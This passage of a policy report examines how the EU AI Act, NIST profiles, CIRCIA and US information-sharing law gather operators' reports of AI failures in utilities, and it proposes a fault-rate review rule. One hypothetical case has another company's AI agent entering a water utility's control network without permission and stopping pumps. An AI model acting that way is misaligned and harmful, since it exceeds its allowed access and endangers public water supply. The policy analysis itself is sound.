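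While it investigates, the vendor must inform the authorities before altering the controller in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It does not have to wait for their permission, so it can notify them on Monday afternoon and send other customers a fix that evening.

The NIS2 reports will mainly describe how the intruder got in and what the attack did to the water supply. The vendor's report should explain why the model accepted the false readings. If the exception exempts the vendor from filing that report, the market surveillance authority may still hear from the utility, because Article 26 contains no such exception. But the utility probably cannot explain the model's mistake. The two authorities would need to share their files before anyone could decide whether to improve the password, the model or both.

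Other towns may use the same controller. Article 20 requires the vendor to correct the fault and, where applicable, inform the operators that use the product, but only if the vendor concludes that the product does not comply with the Act. If it decides that the product complied and blames only the intruder, the other utilities would depend on the authorities or an information-sharing body for a warning.

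### How a report could change the requirements

The Commission could respond most quickly by updating its guidelines. After the burst main, for instance, it could add an example stating that a detector that reads pressure sensors is a safety component even if its vendor sells it for cybersecurity. Article 73 requires the Commission to assess its incident guidance regularly, so it will have opportunities to consider such cases. But guidelines can only explain the law, and a court may disagree with them.

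Harmonised standards would have more effect on products. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. A revised standard could specify that providers test pressure models against false readings from several sensors at once. Articles 26, 72 and 73 do not require anyone to send incident reports to the committees that write the standards, so someone from the Commission, a vendor or a utility would have to bring them the evidence.

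The clearest formal link is in Article 7, which lets the Commission add or modify high-risk uses within the areas that Annex III already lists. The Commission has to consider several criteria, including whether a use has already caused harm, as shown for example by reports to national authorities. In principle, operators' reports could therefore lead the Commission to add intrusion detectors for control systems to Annex III. The Commission reviews the list every year. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to an amendment and can extend this by another three.

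Exempt systems produce few of the reports that would justify ending their exemption. A utility whose exempt detector misses an attack may report the attack under NIS2, but NIS2 does not specifically require it to record how the detector's accuracy had changed since installation. Cybersecurity authorities could help by adding two questions to their incident forms: whether an AI system was involved, and whether it performed as the vendor had promised.

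### What exists so far

None of these routes has been tested for operators' reports, because Article 26 does not yet apply. Much of the supporting guidance is also late.

| Instrument | Date in the law | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on serious incidents | 2 August 2025 | Draft and reporting template published in September 2025 |
| Guidelines on classification | 2 February 2026 | Draft published in May 2026 |
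| Guidance and template for monitoring plans | 2 September 2027 | Not yet due |
| High-risk duties for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |

The Commission planned to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (*Draft high-risk guidelines*).

The start date of the provider's duties is less certain than the table suggests. The Omnibus postponed the rules on classification and the requirements for high-risk systems, but left the start date of Articles 72 and 73 unchanged. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats these articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. The articles probably have little effect on Annex III systems before December 2027, because the rule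 that makes those systems high-risk does not apply until then.

Many systems will remain outside the Act even after that date. If a vendor lawfully sells the first unit of a controller before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules unless the design changes significantly. Given how long industrial equipment lasts, such controllers could stay in use for many years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which may help where a town runs its own waterworks. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to avoid redesigning an old product, even when a redesign would make it more secure.

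### Was the delay justified?

More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. They got a 16-month delay for Annex III systems. The practical case for a delay was strong, because companies would have had to assess their products before the standards were ready, and some countries had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. A vendor might have paid for tests in 2026 and then had to repeat them once the standards appeared. In the Omnibus, the EU accepted that these problems had made compliance more expensive than it had expected.

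Critics can reply that the delay covers duties that do not depend on the missing standards. A utility can keep its logs for six months, or tell a vendor that a pump model has failed, without a harmonised standard. Meanwhile, attackers' tools keep improving. Even at AISI's older and slower estimate, the length of cyber task that AI models can complete would quadruple in 16 months.

The critics are right about the duty to inform. The EU could have postponed the conformity assessments and still required operators, starting in August 2026, to tell providers about failures. Vendors and standards committees would then have had more than a year of field experience before the full rules applied. Operators can still get some of that experience by writing the duties in Articles 26 and 72 into contracts they sign before December 2027, but small utilities may not be able to persuade their vendors to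 agree.

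## US agencies and AI guidance: how operators' experience is collected

US agencies rely mostly on operators to volunteer their experience with AI. An operator can join a mailing list, comment on a draft, attend a roundtable or share threat information through its sector's centre. A large mandatory scheme for reporting cyber incidents is nearly complete, but it would probably miss most AI model failures that did not involve an intruder.

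### NIST's planned infrastructure profile

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary, general method for managing the risks of an AI system throughout its life. A profile adapts such a framework to one field. On 7 April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed a profile for critical infrastructure that would cover both office IT and operational technology (OT). The profile would suggest practices for operators to consider, then help them explain their needs to developers and vendors in terms those companies can act on. For example, a water utility might replace "the model must be reliable" in a contract with "the model must warn staff when the water is colder than in any test".

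Sheh and Stanley's examples of AI systems with features that make them more trustworthy include a plant-monitoring system that resists deceptive inputs and is itself monitored for conditions it wasn't verified in. That monitoring could have caught the shift in conductivity at the SWaT test plant, but not the water utility's cheaper pump seals, which didn't change the vibration readings.

Another example is an AI agent that responds to cyber incidents on its own, within tested limits. This requires more care in a plant than in an office, because an agent that disconnects a suspicious controller may also stop a pump. The tests would therefore have to cover the physical process as well as the network.

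NIST wants operators to describe their current and planned uses of AI, the governance problems specific to infrastructure, and the policies that need reinterpreting for AI. It also asks about points of confusion, other standards that the profile should match, and gaps in practical guidance. These questions are useful for finding where existing advice is unclear, but NIST's examples do not include false-alarm counts, missed faults or the time staff needed to restore an older model. Operators can volunteer these figures, but NIST should ask for them because the profile could otherwise recommend a monitoring method that is easy to understand but detects very little.

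NIST's *Concept Note*, the web page that accompanies the proposal, invites people from every sector, role and part of the supply chain to join a "community of interest". Members receive announcements by email, and NIST planned a Slack channel for informal discussion. Sheh and Stanley also mention seminars, working sessions, position papers and comments on drafts.

A chat channel can quickly reveal that a definition makes no sense to plant engineers, but it is a poor source for learning how often a model fails. A utility is unlikely to describe a weakness in its pump controllers where its vendor and dozens of strangers can read it, and the views of the members who write most can easily be mistaken for those of the whole group.

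### The Cyber AI Profile as a precedent

NIST had already used much the same process for NIST IR 8596, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft profile for organisations of all kinds (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025).

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Concept paper | February 2025 |
| Public workshop | April 2025 |
| Three public working sessions | August and September 2025 |
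| Comments open on the preliminary draft | 16 December 2025 |
| Comments close | 30 January 2026 |

The preliminary draft came ten months after the concept paper. At the same pace, the infrastructure profile would reach this stage in about February 2027, and at least one more draft would follow. This pace is faster than that of the grid's monitoring standard, largely because nobody has to vote on the text or comply with it.

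The Cyber AI Profile has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. One water utility might have to do all three by protecting its pump model from tampering, running an AI intrusion detector, and preparing for an intruder who uses a frontier model. The infrastructure profile has a wider aim, since a trustworthy pump model also has to be safe and reliable when nobody attacks it.

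Megas and colleagues mostly ask reviewers about the document itself, such as whether it should appear as a spreadsheet and which terms belong in the glossary. They also ask whether there are significant gaps between current practice and what AI requires. An operator could answer with measurements, but NIST warns that all comments are subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. A careful security manager would therefore leave out the most useful details.

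The draft is nearly 100 pages long, and reviewers had 45 days to read it, including Christmas and New Year. A large power company can assign someone to do this, but at a utility with two IT staff, they would have to set aside other security work.

### Who takes part

CISA and its partners credit BP, five technology or security companies and some unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations with contributing to the December 2025 guidance, which makes BP the only infrastructure operator named. BP's engineers surely know industrial equipment well, but a company of that size can negotiate with vendors and staff its own security centre, so the guidance's advice on contracts suits it better than it suits a town waterworks.

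A more recent attempt to gather views came from the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure sectors, government and the cybersecurity community. It makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, in three areas:

- Strengthen baseline cybersecurity.
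- Make it possible to use AI-enabled cyber defences in OT.
- Improve resilience during disruptions.

The coalition argues mainly that US policy on AI security should make keeping services running a central objective. This is sensible, given how few organisations say they could sustain manual operations for more than two days. Officials who care about resilience need feedback on how long staff ran the plant without the AI, as well as on how an intruder got in.

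The coalition has a commercial interest in the result. Its founding members in 2022 included Claroty and Nozomi Networks, which sell industrial security products, and firms like these would gain customers if AI defences were more widely used. The recommendations may still be right, but the 70 participants were not a representative sample of operators. They had accepted an invitation to discuss AI threats, and some were officials or security specialists. The case for practising manual control is easier to trust because it requires fewer new products.

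Small utilities are hard to reach by any of these routes. Claroty describes municipal utilities, water districts and rural hospitals as falling below a "cyber poverty line", with small teams, old equipment and little money for security. Claroty has a commercial interest because these organizations are potential customers, but its description is consistent with the staff shortages that attendees reported at NIST's workshops.

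Trade associations can speak for some of these utilities. *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* (Riley, 2026) lists the American Public Power Association and the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association among 35 groups that wrote to Congress in November. Associations are good at explaining that their members cannot afford a rule. The dispute over wider grid monitoring suggests that they have less reason to collect evidence that would support a costly one.

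NIST could reach small utilities more directly by asking less of them. A researcher could phone 50 randomly chosen utilities and ask each whether it uses AI near its control systems, what last went wrong and what staff did about it. At half an hour per call, the survey would take 25 hours of utility staff time and would include people who have never heard of the mailing list.

Separately, the White House announced a federal task force on 4 October that will work with infrastructure providers, AI companies and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is due by about 1 February 2027, which allows enough time to hear from associations but hardly enough to measure how deployed models perform.

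### Incident reports under CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will make it mandatory to report serious cyber incidents. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the government had historically relied on voluntary cooperation, and the attacks involving SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline raised concerns about this approach. Organisations will have to report a covered incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

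CISA's rule will determine who has to report. Under the version proposed in April 2024, an organisation in any of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors would have to report if it is too large to count as a small business or meets a criterion specific to its sector. A small utility would therefore be exempt only if it met none of its sector's criteria. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to report, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

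The proposal covers incidents with at least one of four effects: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious effect on safety and resilience; a significant disruption of operations; or a significant compromise through a third party. The affected computer does not have to control any infrastructure, so a power company might have to report that intruders stole customer records even if the power stayed on.

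CISA held town halls on the proposal in June 2026. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, report that participants expected it to produce too many low-value reports and duplicate other agencies' rules. Some also worried that CISA would accumulate descriptions of operators' networks and unrepaired weaknesses, which would be useful to attackers. CISA repeatedly responded by asking for proposed wording, examples or objective criteria. An operator is therefore more likely to succeed if it brings replacement text and a case in which the current proposal would fail than if it only asks for a narrower rule.

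CISA missed the statutory deadline for the final CIRCIA rule and then a target of September 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October and that the review was still pending on 11 November. The review can take up to 90 days, which would be until 30 December. Operators have no duty to report under CIRCIA until the rule takes effect.

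### AI failures without an intruder

National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) quotes a definition of a cyber incident that covers an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the information on it. Whether a failed AI model counts depends largely on the phrase "without lawful authority." The table applies this definition to hypothetical cases at a water utility. Its answers are inferences, and the final rule could change them.

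| What happens | Would the utility have to report it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder feeds the pump model false readings and a main bursts | Probably, because the intruder had no authority to alter the data |
| Another company's AI agent enters the control network without permission and stops the pumps | Probably, even if nobody intended the intrusion |
| The vendor installs an approved update and the model starts to miss bursts | Probably not |
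| The utility changes its pumps and the model loses accuracy | No |
| The model fails and nobody knows why | Only once the utility reasonably believes that a covered incident occurred |

A utility that keeps poor logs may never have grounds to believe that anyone interfered with its AI model, so it may never have to report. Utilities that monitor well would file most of the reports and could look less secure than those that monitor poorly.

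A law about cyber incidents can reasonably exclude failures that no attacker caused, because CISA needs quick warnings of attacks and would struggle to find them among thousands of reports about badly trained models. But the exclusion leaves nobody to collect reports of those failures. An update could make the same controller less accurate for every operator using it, and CISA might hear about it only when an attacker exploited the problem.

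CISA's voluntary reporting form has the same emphasis. In the version introduced on 9 November, users indicate whether an incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or social engineering (manipulating people). According to MeriTalk, the form also uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' techniques, so that analysts can connect incidents that seem unrelated. This makes reports easier to compare, and AI failures need an equivalent vocabulary. CISA says that feedback from the cybersecurity community prompted this improvement to the form.

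### Legal protection for operators that share

Operators share most warnings outside these formal reports, through sector centres such as WaterISAC or directly with each other. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages such sharing and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), lets companies voluntarily share threat information with the government and among themselves. Without the Act, companies that share information lose limits on their legal liability, disclosure under public-records law, antitrust claims and regulators' use of what they share, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*.

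Congress has let the government's cyber information-sharing law lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The first lapse began on 30 September 2025. The latest extension ran only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, but the Senate had not passed its own version by early November (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026).

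Short extensions cause problems even while the law is in force. A utility that wants to send its sector's centre a weekly file of alerts needs its lawyers to approve an agreement, and they may advise against one if the legal protection could end within three months. Staff who share information by telephone during an attack can resume quickly after a lapse, but a database that depends on continuous contributions would have gaps.

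Renewal alone would not fully protect reports about AI models, because the law concerns threat indicators and defensive measures. A technique for deceiving a pump model would probably qualify as a threat indicator, but a table showing that the model misses 30% of worn bearings might not, unless it also revealed a weakness that an attacker could use. The House bill would add a definition of AI and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. It would help more if it also stated that records of a model's performance are protected too.

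CIRCIA contains separate protections. Fein and colleagues mention exemptions from public-records requests, preservation of legal privilege, and a ban on enforcement based on what a report contains. An operator could therefore get firmer protection for a compulsory report about an attack than for a voluntary comment to NIST about a model that nobody attacked, although giving the voluntary comment the firmer protection would better help agencies learn about AI failures.

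### What Executive Order 14409 changes

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and volunteers from the AI industry and infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm those it finds, and prioritize repairs and patches. It could use operators' experience, but the order imposes no reporting duty on them.

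To set these priorities, the clearinghouse needs to learn from operators how long a plant must wait before it can install a patch. If AI tools found 200 flaws in industrial controllers in a month, it would make sense to start with those that operators could neither patch soon nor isolate. The vendors who write the patches often cannot tell which flaws these are.

The order's text is about software flaws. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides AI risks to infrastructure into weaknesses or failures in the AI systems that operators deploy and malicious use of AI against those operators. The clearinghouse mainly addresses malicious use. A report that a model underestimates water pressure during droughts would probably not belong in a queue of software vulnerabilities.

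The order also directs CISA to make it easier for operators such as local utilities to obtain cybersecurity tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". It sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models and help choose the "trusted partners" who get them next. These partners could include infrastructure companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

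Early access would give utilities more time to test a new model against a copy of their own control network. What other operators could learn from the results depends on who becomes a trusted partner. If the partners were all from the largest power companies, they would learn little about how a model performs against a water utility that still uses default passwords.

### What a useful report contains

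None of these channels reliably collects comparable facts about deployed AI models. A short report from an operator could supply them. The incident in the table is invented.

| Item | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Links faults that follow the same update | Version 4.2, installed on 3 May |
| Function | Shows what depends on the model | Warns staff of dangerous pressure; cannot send commands |
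| Deviation | Replaces an impression with a measurement | Missed 3 of 5 confirmed bursts; version 4.1 missed 1 of 20 |
| Consequence | Separates a nuisance from a danger | Two streets lost water for six hours |
| Remedy | Tells other operators what worked | Staff restored version 4.1 in 40 minutes |
| Hours in use | Turns a count into a rate | 2,900 hours, to 1 September |

The form should let the operator answer "unknown" to any question about the cause, because a utility that must decide between drift and an attack before reporting will either wait or guess. The operator should also be able to correct the report later, as CIRCIA's supplemental reports allow.

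A count of faults means little without the hours in use, though operators may find this the strangest item because it has nothing to do with the fault. Six faulty sites out of 40 is 15%, while six out of 4,000 is 0.15%. If every site used the model continuously for six months, the small group would have had one fault for every 29,200 hours of use, and the large group one for every 2.92 million hours.

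Fault rates should account for operating time as well as the number of sites. A version that caused one fault at each of 6 sites out of 40 in its first week would be far worse than one that did so over a year. The vendor should supply the number of active installations of each version, since an operator knows only its own. Operators that had no faults should also report their hours of use, or the total will include only sites with faults.

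### How a fault rate could trigger a review

The following rule is an illustration, and no agency uses it. A regulator decides that a certain kind of pump model may cause five faults per 100 site-years, where a site-year is one site using the model for a year. It could base this figure on the equipment that the model replaced. Every six months, it calculates the expected number of faults for each version, μ, by multiplying the accepted rate by the site-years. If faults occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing k or more by chance:

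P(k or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−μ) μ^i ÷ i!, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

The regulator begins a review when this probability falls below 1%.

| Sites using the version | Site-years in six months | Expected faults | Faults that trigger a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| 400 | 200 | 10 | 19 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 125 |

Six faults at 40 sites would trigger a review, because six or more would occur by chance only about 0.06% of the time. Six faults at 4,000 sites would not, but the regulator should still be suspicious because it expected about 100. Either the model is much more reliable than expected or most operators are not reporting faults.

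Under-reporting can also keep the small group from reaching the rule's trigger. If operators report one fault in five, six faults will produce one or two reports, well below the threshold. The regulator could pay a random panel of 50 utilities, including small ones, to report every month even if nothing went wrong. The panel would be too small to detect rare faults, but the regulator could compare its fault rate with everyone else's to estimate how many faults ordinary reporting misses.

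Faults are also not always independent. One bad update can disable 30 sites in the same hour, and attackers do not strike at random. The regulator therefore needs a second rule that a single fault triggers a review if it injured someone or let an outsider control equipment. In a review, engineers should examine the version and its records without requiring every operator to switch it off. With 200 versions to watch, up to two reviews would start by chance every six months, which seems acceptable.

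The result of a review could go to whoever can act on it. If the fault came from one update, the vendor can withdraw that update. If versions from several vendors failed after routine pump replacements, NIST could add a test for that situation to its profile, and a regulator could later require it.

### Voluntary or mandatory requirements for AI

The current administration prefers the voluntary route. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes the administration as governing AI mainly through cybersecurity, procurement and similar policies instead of a separate set of regulations. This approach has good practical arguments behind it. Few monitoring methods have been shown to work in live use, so a detailed mandate could force operators to buy ineffective tools. TSA had to replace its hurried pipeline instructions within a year.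 NIST can correct a bad recommendation without a ballot, and engineers may speak more openly to an agency that cannot fine them.

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that a report mostly benefits others. The utility that files it spends staff time and risks embarrassment, while other utilities learn to avoid the same fault. Congress concluded that voluntary reporting was not enough for cyber incidents, and there is little reason to expect utilities to be more open about AI failures that customers never notice. A law can also make a vendor disclose how many sites use a model, which a small utility cannot do.

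Uncertainty about methods is a reason to leave monitoring techniques voluntary, but it does not justify letting vendors withhold installation counts or operators run models without recording their versions. A reasonable first rule would require operators to log model versions and report serious deviations on a short form, and vendors to count active installations. It should protect the reports from public disclosure and from use in enforcement, as CIRCIA does.

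Opponents could object that short forms usually get longer, and that "AI" is too vague a term for a legal duty. To limit both problems, Congress could first apply the requirement to models that can send commands to equipment or whose warnings staff rely on to prevent physical harm. It could also make the requirement expire after three years. To get it renewed, the responsible agency would have to name the faults that operators' reports revealed and the guidance it changed as a result.
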